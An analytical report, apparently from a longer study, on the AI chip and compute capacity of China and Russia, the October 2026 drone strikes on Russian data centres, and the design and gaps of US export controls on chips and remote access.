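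**Fabrication.** A chip factory prints circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by shining light through a pattern. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

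**Yield.** A single speck of dust can ruin a die, so larger dies fail more often. In the simplest model,

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

SMIC's real yields are not public, but Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, implying 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At this rate, only 18 percent of the 910C's large dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's smaller ones. The smaller dies would double the usable silicon from each wafer, which is probably why Huawei chose to make a weaker chip.

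**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor, reduces the time an AI chip spends waiting for data. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, dominate its production, and the United States bars all three from selling it to China. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the ban took effect, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year.

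The available memory determines which chips Huawei makes. The first three columns below are Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The last column divides Epoch AI's total, counting each 950 as half an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
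| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of Huawei's output for the year thus depends on foreign memory. The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in late November, reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, and that Huawei doesn't disclose who makes its own HBM. Without the 240,000 chips attributed to Chinese HBM, the total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

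An earlier forecast by SemiAnalysis sounds much more optimistic, but it mostly concerns die production. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculated that a third of that could supply millions of Ascend dies. Both analyses can be right, because data centres can't use the dies without memory.

**Software.** Developers have to write their programs for a particular kind of chip, and Nvidia's tools are years ahead of Huawei's. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chip division says the software barrier has shrunk considerably in the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, and DeepSeek has published tools to help others use Ascend. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese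 chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this and several similar claims. But Inc. Russia reports that in September DeepSeek and other leading developers were still training on Nvidia chips and using Chinese ones mainly to run finished models.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by joining many of them together. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's links 384, and a newer one is designed to link 8,192, although chips far apart in the larger system have to share connections, which may cause delays. The 384-chip system needs nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's. China can supply that power more easily than most countries because it has electricity to spare.

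Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 of these "super-nodes" with the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, they would require about 384,000 chips, which is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei made 610,000 of them by the end of 2025. Huawei's claim to outsell Nvidia in China is harder to check because it rests on the company's own data.

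DeepSeek's plans illustrate how tight supply is. It intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of all the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The site would be about as powerful as the Horinger campus is today. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components.

### Will the shortage end?

China's chip shortage probably won't end this decade. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. That is about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, which should be nearly 100 million a year by then. If Chinese memory production grew very fast, Huawei's output might reach 12 to 18 million in 2030.

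Domestic lithography is unlikely to help before then. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030, and Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has acknowledged that the industry still has to rely on DUV, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei's workaround, "LogicFolding", stacks two layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. Its first phone chip made this way is 54 percent denser than the last. Huawei aims by 2031 to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, roughly what TSMC plans to produce in 2029.

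AI chips are much larger and hotter than phone chips, so success with a phone chip doesn't guarantee success with an AI chip. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in 2028. However, China can still import most of the tools needed for two-layer stacking, so this is the part of the forecast most likely to be too pessimistic.

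### What military documents show

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as the coming form of war, and the military's public requests and contracts for AI are consistent with that view.

The contracts announced in 2023 and 2024 were too small to pay for frontier models. The average award of about $256,000 would buy seven H100s at Western prices, but holding a trillion-parameter model in memory takes about thirteen. Even if the military had spent the contracts' combined $535.5 million entirely on chips, it could have bought only about 15,000, which would provide less than a fifth of Horinger's computing power. The sums are consistent with adapting existing open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's.

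The notices don't reveal whether the systems worked, whether officers trust them or whether any unit uses AI to choose targets. The classified record could look quite different. The policy of military-civil fusion lets the armed forces ask companies for help, but no public document shows that a leading laboratory has trained a model for them.

### How far the state is involved

The five degrees of involvement look like this for China:

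| Degree | Chinese record | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | State-backed institutes research general AI; companies make all the leading public models | Documented; the absence of a secret frontier model is estimated |
| Finances | State funds invest in AI companies, and the national AI fund has voting shares in DeepSeek | Documented for the funds, claimed for the votes |
| Directs | Pressure to use Chinese chips, approval for travel, the Manus reversal | Documented for Manus, claimed for most of the rest |
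| Buys | Military and civilian contracts | Documented |
| Regulates | Registration of models, proposed export controls | Documented |

China comes closer than the United States to having a state AI programme. The state owns part of a frontier developer and intervenes in how several others operate. It probably does not choose what they train, although outsiders could easily misjudge this. The chip shortage is more certain than any judgment about Beijing's intentions, because estimates of Huawei's output would have to be too low by a factor of more than 20 for it to match Nvidia.

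## Russia: sovereign models without the means to reach the frontier

China's developers are short of good chips, and Russia's have only a tiny fraction as many. Yet two Russian companies produce large general-purpose models, and Russia's armed forces use AI in a major war. Russia's place beside the United States and China depends on whether the comparison is about building the best models or using AI.

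### Sber, Yandex and the state

Sber develops GigaChat and unveiled new versions on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, its annual Moscow conference. Yandex develops Alice AI. Both have few users outside Russia, according to a Bloomberg analysis relayed by Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026), an article on a Belarusian opposition site. The article also reports that Sber's chief executive, German Gref, has said that Russia is well behind the United States and China. His admission is more credible than Sber's claim of near-parity with Chinese models because it doesn't help him sell GigaChat.

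GigaChat is closer to a state programme than any leading American or Chinese model, because the Russian state owns a majority of its developer, Sber. Yandex is privately owned, and Russian investors bought it from its Dutch parent in 2024.

Bloomberg judges that the security services, above all the Federal Security Service (FSB), increasingly shape AI policy and put control ahead of economic development. Outsiders can't easily check this, but it is consistent with a recent decree. Bryanski reports in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia* (Reuters) that Russian companies now need the security services' permission to use data centres abroad.

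### What makes a model Russian

The news agency Regnum writes that Russia is among the few countries with their own models, and that Russian specialists develop and train them independently on domestic computing power. The claim is hard to judge because a model's design, weights, training data and chips can each be domestic or foreign.

Yandex said in 2025 that it had trained its small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch but had started the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Starting from existing weights keeps most of what the original model learned, so the developer only has to do further training. Sber says that it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch, although the design closely follows DeepSeek's. Using a published design saves many experiments, but the developer still has to do the full training run. Outsiders can test Sber's claim because the company published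 the weights in late 2025, and a retrained model's weights usually stay numerically close to those of the original.

"Domestic computing power" can only mean that the computers are located in Russia. Bryanski reports that Russia makes no advanced chips, and that the supercomputers it uses to train AI contain older Nvidia chips from before the full-scale war in Ukraine.

The official claim is therefore fair in a limited sense. Russia is probably one of the few countries, France among them, with a company that can train a large model from scratch. But the claim is wrong if "own" means independent of foreign technology, and having such a company doesn't show how good its models are.

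The government wants more independence than its companies can deliver. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, President Vladimir Putin demanded that Russia carry out the full cycle of developing and training its foundation models without foreign software libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). Charter97 reports that Rosneft, the state-controlled oil company, has said that requiring purely domestic development and training on Russian data is technically unworkable.

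### Putin's change of mind

On 1 September 2017 Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would rule the world. People have quoted the remark ever since as evidence of Russia's ambition. He withdrew it at the AI Journey conference in November 2026. In remarks published by TASS, he said that the situation had changed "radically" and that having even the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority.

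In his 2026 speech, Putin also proposed a new national action plan and an AI strategy that runs to 2036. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) can be read as saying that the existing strategy already runs to 2036, but that strategy dates from 2019 and ends in 2030, as HSE, a Moscow university, notes in an account of an earlier conference. At that conference, a deputy prime minister quoted Putin as saying that Russia must become a global leader in creating AI as well as in applying it. The 2026 speech gave much more attention to applying it. Putin wants to direct investment towards finished products and hopes AI will make up for a shortage of workers.

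Even so, he said that Russia was "betting on sovereign foundation models" and gave two reasons. Foreign suppliers had already left Russian businesses stranded once and might suddenly cut them off again. A model trained on foreign values would also pass those values on to millions of users. According to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026), he asked the government for measures, including legislation, to speed up the adoption of Russian models.

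Putin was less confident about financing frontier models. At an event hosted by the bank Sber, he said that the cost of the most advanced models keeps rising and that overcoming the barriers would take "huge new investments" with no guarantee of commercial success. He warned that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. In a speech that 72news.ru reported on 1 December, he said that companies were borrowing to buy chips for data centres when neither the chips nor the data centres existed yet.

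In a widely reported part of the speech, Putin called shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components a bottleneck. In the wording given by the state news agency Prime, he was talking about the "technological race" in general. Charter97 presented the remark as an acknowledgement of Russia's own problems, but Putin had earlier described Russia's energy reserves as a competitive advantage in AI, as the Moscow news site m24.ru points out.

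Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), an article on a Bulgarian opinion site, describes the retreat as partly a sober diagnosis and partly a manoeuvre forced by lack of money. That is a sensible reading. A leader who can't win a race has an obvious motive for saying that winning no longer matters, but China's government also stresses adoption, despite having far more chips. The speech is good evidence of what the Kremlin thinks Russia can afford, but weak evidence of how much frontier AI matters.

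### How much computing power Russia has

Russia's known stock of AI chips is very small. A source cited by the newspaper Kommersant says that three Yandex machines, named Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, account for 73 percent of the country's supercomputer capacity and that Sber has another 23 percent. According to published specifications, the three Yandex machines contain about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. An A100 performs a little under a third as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. If that is 73 percent of the total, the whole country has the equivalent of about 1,600 H100s, compared with 1.2 million at Colossus 2 alone.

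By the training formula, all 1,600 working together at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would need about 25 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. They would need three and a half months to match the much smaller run that Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Russia's known machines therefore couldn't come near the largest American runs, but they could produce a respectable model if Russian engineers were as efficient as Moonshot's, had few failed runs and needed few experiments.

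Russia's true stock of AI chips is certainly larger. The percentages leave only 4 percent for everyone except Yandex and Sber, so they almost certainly cover only publicly known supercomputers. They would omit chips in ordinary data centres, chips held by the military and chips bought through intermediaries since 2022. But even ten times as many chips would take two and a half years to match the computation used in training Grok 4.

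Buying more chips is difficult. American sanctions have halted direct imports, and Russian buyers pay intermediaries up to twice the Western price. Gref went to China in May to discuss access to the country's most advanced chips, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. Huawei's output falls far short of Chinese demand, so China has little to spare. An executive at the Russian software company Orion soft told Kommersant that the average server price had risen four- to fivefold since 2022 and that companies could buy about 35 percent less equipment than in 2020.

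Russia has plenty of electricity overall, but not always where data centres need it. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, says that most of the country's computing is in the Moscow region, and his ministry wants to steer new sites to regions with surplus power. The development director of RTK-TsOD, a data-centre operator, says the main limits on large new sites are the availability of power in the right place and the time it takes to connect. The 30 largest operators expanded by only 7 percent in 2025, and by the end of the year customers wanted 150 to 200 MW more than the market could supply.

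Money is scarce too. Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor, says that a serious attempt to build a competitor would cost several billion dollars or even tens of billions, which Russian business doesn't have, and that the government seems to be spending its money on other things (UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, citing the New York Times). The federal AI project's planned $750 million over six years is well short of even his lower figure. Bloomberg found that the arms industry had absorbed much of the investment and many of the specialists.

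The war has also driven skilled people abroad. Nobody has published a good count of how many worked on AI, so the size of this loss is less certain than the shortage of chips. Putin's claim that Russian AI researchers are among the most cited in the world, even if true, doesn't show whether they still live in Russia. Those who stay have very few chips to work with.

These shortages are less of an obstacle to adopting AI, which Putin now emphasises. A study by the technology site CNews, based on interviews between July and September 2026, found that most Russian customers wanted balanced systems for running models and did not need the largest clusters. A bank can run a chatbot, or a factory can predict when a machine will fail, with modest hardware.

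### The October drone strikes

Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres in October 2026. Kyiv called the strikes on Yandex a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The table follows Kommersant's account.

| Date in October | Site | Capacity | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Yandex, Ryazan region | 12 MW | Completely out of action; held two supercomputers |
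| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | 63 MW | Partly out of action |
| 10–11 | Yandex, Vladimir region | 40 MW | Stopped; holds the Galushkin supercomputer |
| 14 | Sber, Balakovo | 82 MW planned | Still under construction; damage undisclosed |
| 18 | VK (a social-media company), Leningrad region | Undisclosed | Transformers and a warehouse damaged |

The widely quoted figure of 11 percent of national data-centre capacity looks too high. The three Yandex sites total 115 MW, or about 6 percent of the 1.8 GW that Kommersant gives for the country, and part of the Kaluga site kept working. Adding the 82 MW planned at Balakovo would bring the share to 11 percent, but that site was unfinished, and the Moscow Times links the figure to an article it published on 12 October, two days before the Balakovo strike. The figure is more likely based on a national total of about 1 GW, perhaps one that leaves out some types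 of data centre.

"Up to six months of repairs" is also misleading, because Kommersant's original source was describing how long replacement equipment takes to arrive. Roman Chustuzian of the investment firm Kama Flow later gave the newspaper estimates of two to six months to replace power and cooling equipment, about a year and a half for a new building, and up to two years for a supercomputer under sanctions.

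For AI, the supercomputers matter much more than the megawatts. All three of Yandex's were at sites that the drones hit, so the strikes put at risk nearly three-quarters of the country's known supercomputer capacity. It is unclear whether the machines survived. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said that the real scale of the damage was unknown, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*. Kommersant's source puts the cost of restoration at several hundred billion roubles, or at least $2 billion. That figure more plausibly covers the sites and all their servers than the supercomputers alone, because chips with the same computing power as the supercomputers would cost less than $100 million even at Russian prices.

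Yandex recovered most of its ordinary business fairly quickly, but it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА* reports that by 10 November the company had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and said the rest was permanently lost.

Sber's unfinished site in Balakovo, a town with a nuclear power station, would have been large by Russian standards. Its 82 MW could run nearly 60,000 H100s, but the planned investment of 122 billion roubles (about $1.3 billion) would cover less than half the cost of that many chips at Russian prices. Sber therefore probably intended much of the space for ordinary computing.

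Russia's pursuit of sovereignty made the damage worse. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, finds that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while sanctions and Russia's own rules concentrated Russia's critical systems at home. The new decree on foreign data centres relaxes those rules, but it also revives Putin's worry that a foreign government could switch off the computers a Russian company rents.

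UNIAN, again relaying the New York Times, reports that Putin also approved a programme to build data centres in Kuzbass and Yakutia, coal regions far from Ukraine, where disused mines could shelter them. Remote sites suit training, which doesn't require quick responses to users. The programme would also fit Shadaev's wish to move computing to regions with spare power, but it would not supply the chips the data centres need.

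For any country whose army uses commercial computers, the strikes also raise the question of when a data centre is a lawful target. Kubo Mačák, an expert in humanitarian law quoted by UA.News, says it is one only if it contributes effectively to military operations and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Running military AI tools could meet the first condition, but hosting propaganda accounts alone wouldn't. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, thinks the strikes probably broke the law.

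### What Russia can do without a frontier model

Bloomberg reports that Russia already uses AI to guide strike drones, recognise faces, censor the internet and run propaganda bots. None of these uses requires a frontier model. Weight and battery power limit a drone's onboard software more than the size of a country's data centres does.

Russia's drone software needs good data, which the war supplies. Drones record real targets in smoke, snow and camouflage, along with their own misses, and engineers can use the recordings to train the next version. Neither the United States nor China has as much recent data of this kind from its own forces, but Ukraine does. The advantage is also narrow, because footage of tanks doesn't help train a better general-purpose model. Outsiders know little about how well the Russian systems work.

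A downloaded model could help Russia most with hacking. Its intelligence services were skilled hackers before modern AI, as they showed in 2020 when they broke into American government agencies through SolarWinds software. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in hacking and need few chips to run. Russia could therefore use models far better than any it could train, and Bloomberg finds that it increasingly relies on Chinese and Western open weights. It isn't publicly known how much these models have improved Russian hacking operations. According to TASS, Putin said that specialists call October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, but he didn't say who was behind them.

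Propaganda needs even less computing power. After the October strikes, users of the social network X reported fewer pro-Russian bots, but independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns, according to UA.News.

Foreign partners could ease the chip shortage. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, says it is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, the full order would contain 2,400 chips, equivalent to about 5,500 H100s and more than three times the known Russian stock. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin at AI Journey that Russian companies were welcome in his country.

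This does not mean that Sber will get to use the cluster. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, renounced his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with Russia. Kazakhstan would also risk its own chip supply by giving Sber access. It is the only country to have joined both an American-led AI initiative and a Chinese-led rival, and Washington is signalling that Kazakhstan may have to choose between them, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*.

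Russia's nuclear arsenal is a reason to take the country seriously however its AI models develop. The arsenal predates generative AI and deters attack without it.

### Where that leaves Russia

Russia does not rank with the United States and China as a builder of frontier models. Its dependence on foreign chips is well documented, and a single American site is estimated to have several hundred times its computing power, a gap too large to be explained by any plausible error in the estimates. Russia will almost certainly not train a frontier model on its own hardware before the end of 2028. It could plausibly be in the second tier, perhaps a year or more behind, but this will remain unproven until independent evaluators test GigaChat and Alice AI alongside other countries' models.

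Russia deserves much closer attention as a user of AI. Its access to capable Chinese models is documented, since anyone can download them, but accounts of how much its army and intelligence services have benefited rest mostly on claims. A confirmed bulk purchase of Huawei chips, or a Russian developer renting a large cluster in Kazakhstan, would be a better reason to raise the estimate of what Russia can build than another speech about sovereign models, which would not justify raising it.

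## Designing and judging export controls

Russia and China are both short of AI chips, partly because of American policy. An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government licence before they send certain goods or technology abroad. The United States can apply its controls far beyond its borders because almost every advanced chip is made using American designs, software or machinery. To use that power against a rival's AI, it has to decide what to restrict, where to set the limit, whom to cover and how to catch violators.

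### What to restrict

A state can intervene at several points between the chip factory and the finished model:

| What the state restricts | How it slows a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Reduces the computing power the rival can buy, within months | Chips are small, valuable and easy to smuggle |
| Chipmaking machines | Keeps the rival from making good chips of its own | Takes years to work and needs the help of other countries that make the machines |
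| High-bandwidth memory | Limits how many usable AI chips the rival can assemble | The rival can stockpile before the ban |
| Rented compute | Keeps the rival from using chips abroad that it can't import | Depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are |
| Model weights | Denies the rival a finished model | Weights are easy to copy, and open weights are already public |

These controls work better together than separately. A ban on finished chips leaves the rival's own chipmakers with less foreign competition at home, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how fast they can supply that market. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes American rules of December 2024 as aiming both to delay China's advanced AI and to hold back its chip industry. No hardware control stops a rival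 from downloading open weights or distilling a foreign model.

### Four years of moving limits

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, imposed the first broad limits on AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. The limits covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept most of the computing speed of its best chips. It sold them legally in China for about a year.

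In October 2023 BIS closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it justified by the need to keep China from modernising its military. The new limit was based on total processing performance (TPP), regardless of the links. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some weaker ones that packed a lot of computing into a small area. A companion rule from BIS (2023) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment.

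Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, an example of how a limit on one property of a chip gives the manufacturer a reason to improve another. The H20's TPP was only about 2,400, so it was poor at training models, but it ran them well because its memory was faster than the H100's.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This "AI Diffusion Rule" would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, sorted countries into tiers and restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for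 AI Chips*.

The administration then loosened the limits for China itself. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse such licences with case-by-case review. The law firm Pillsbury gives the new ceilings as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently included the bandwidth ceiling because of its experience with the H20. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919 TPP, only just qualifies.

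The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also limits quantity. A seller may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, and must show that it won't divert factory capacity from American orders. In March the Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that this would allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of everything China could make that year. By Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, a million H200s would only slightly exceed that output. Sales could also fall short of the ceiling, because Beijing limited imports of the H200.

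### Renting what one can't buy

Chinese developers could also use the best chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether this covered chips that a Malaysian data centre bought for itself and then rented to a Chinese customer. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

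BIS addressed purchases first, issuing guidance on 31 May 2026 that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to buy advanced chips, wherever the subsidiary is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had existed since 2023. The guidance did not cover rentals, which were growing quickly.

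ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, a fifth of all the compute they use, but calls its numbers illustrative. Those numbers imply a total of six million, whereas Epoch AI's figures support about four million. That smaller total includes the roughly two million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, a full year of Huawei's output and the rented chips. Rentals would then be closer to 30 percent of the total, though any chips that entered China from abroad in 2026 would lower that share. The location of the rented compute is better documented. About 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

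### The rule of November 2026

BIS's interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS can still revise it after reading public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual attribution as a sign that the government was divided.

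Under the central provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or hands over advanced chips outside the United States needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips involved. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which quotes the text at length, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case.

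The companies in question are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A test of headquarters covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, which a test of location would miss. But a company can move its headquarters. Manus had already left China for Singapore, and a start-up that did the same and had no Chinese parent might pass the test. The rule therefore has data centres check who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer.

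The rule also covers middlemen. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that computing power rented to a non-Chinese company counts towards the limit if that company trains models for a Chinese one or supplies models to it. An operator also can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several of its buildings if they are "linked data centres", meaning sites that a network joins into a single pool, even if the link is purely digital.

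Chip sellers have to do much of the policing. A seller must obtain a data centre's records of its customer checks, and if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. This gives sellers a strong reason to refuse customers who won't answer. Earlier in the month, Nvidia had set a looser condition, requiring operators to get at least 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under Nvidia's condition, a site with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times what the new rule allows without a licence.

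To make smuggling harder, the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. US-headquartered buyers are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it shipped and to whom, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Another provision makes it harder for foreign chip factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some phone makers.

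Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. American export law therefore no longer specifically controls the weights of closed models, although developers have commercial reasons to guard them.

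The largest exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos, posts or products that a user sees. DayOne, which operates the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance does need recommender systems, but the chips that run them can also train a language model. The exemption requires a report to BIS, which can't tell from the chips alone whether the report is true.

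### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

National Law Review works out how many chips of each type it takes to exceed the limit:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The B300 counts as 3.4 H100s here but 2.3 on Epoch AI's scale. The figure here is higher because a chip's TPP comes from whichever number format gives the highest result, and the B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers.

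A data centre can thus rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would then take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 53 years. GPT-5's smaller run would take seven years. The limit looks less strict next to the far smaller run behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The 757 chips could repeat that one in about seven and a half months, though the model would be out of date by the end. They could also hold 58 copies of a trillion-parameter model and serve many users.

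The new limit, equivalent to 757 H100s, is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import each year without a licence. It is low enough to affect companies that run models as well as those that train them, so companies are unlikely to escape it just by being small. But such a low limit is also hard to police. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 757 H100s draw about one megawatt, a tenth of what satellites reliably detect, so BIS has to rely on paperwork, informants and audits.

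### Splitting the demand

If a Chinese developer rented 750 H100s from each of 133 unrelated providers, it would have almost 100,000 chips, and every provider would be below the limit. In theory, that many chips could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about five months.

The rule prevents some of this. BIS counts everything that Chinese companies rent at one data centre or a linked group, so ten Chinese customers with 750 chips each would put one site far over the limit. But as WilmerHale and the other law firms describe the count, it doesn't include what a customer rents from other, unrelated providers. Each provider has to ask who its customers are, but the firms describe no requirement to ask where else those customers rent.

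A test in the 2023 rule closes part of the gap. BIS reads it as requiring a licence if a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. The developer therefore can't avoid the licence requirement by using 133 small data centres that serve only it. Each would need at least 1,500 chips, half of them rented to other customers.

Whether splitting would work depends on what the developer does with the chips. If it joined the 133 sites for one training run, they would arguably become linked data centres, since they would share work over a network as a single system. The run would also be very expensive, because distributed training costs several times as much even at a fiftieth of this size. But splitting would work for running finished models, testing ideas and generating training data, because each job fits inside one site and needs no connection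 to the others. The rule's wording doesn't clearly prevent splitting for these uses.

If BIS discovers the pattern, it can inform individual companies that they need a licence for particular customers, whatever the totals. But it first has to notice that the same developer or its front companies appear in 133 sets of records.

Another, simpler gap is that the rule doesn't cover Chinese companies renting chips in American data centres, because those chips have never been exported. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but that may not be enough, because the rule's legal basis is the movement or use of chips abroad.

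### Can BIS regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is a service, and BIS used to advise cloud companies that its rules didn't cover it. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly give it power over such rentals, but Congress hasn't passed it. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the authority.

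BIS answers that it still regulates the chips. It has long had the power to forbid exports for a particular purpose, and serving a Chinese customer on a large scale is now a forbidden purpose. This argument seems sound for future chip sales. It also works fairly well when a data centre later changes its customers, since BIS treats a switch to a forbidden use as a new transfer of the chips.

The argument is weakest for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. An operator that carries on as before has neither moved the chips nor changed their use. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such an operator would break by continuing without a licence.

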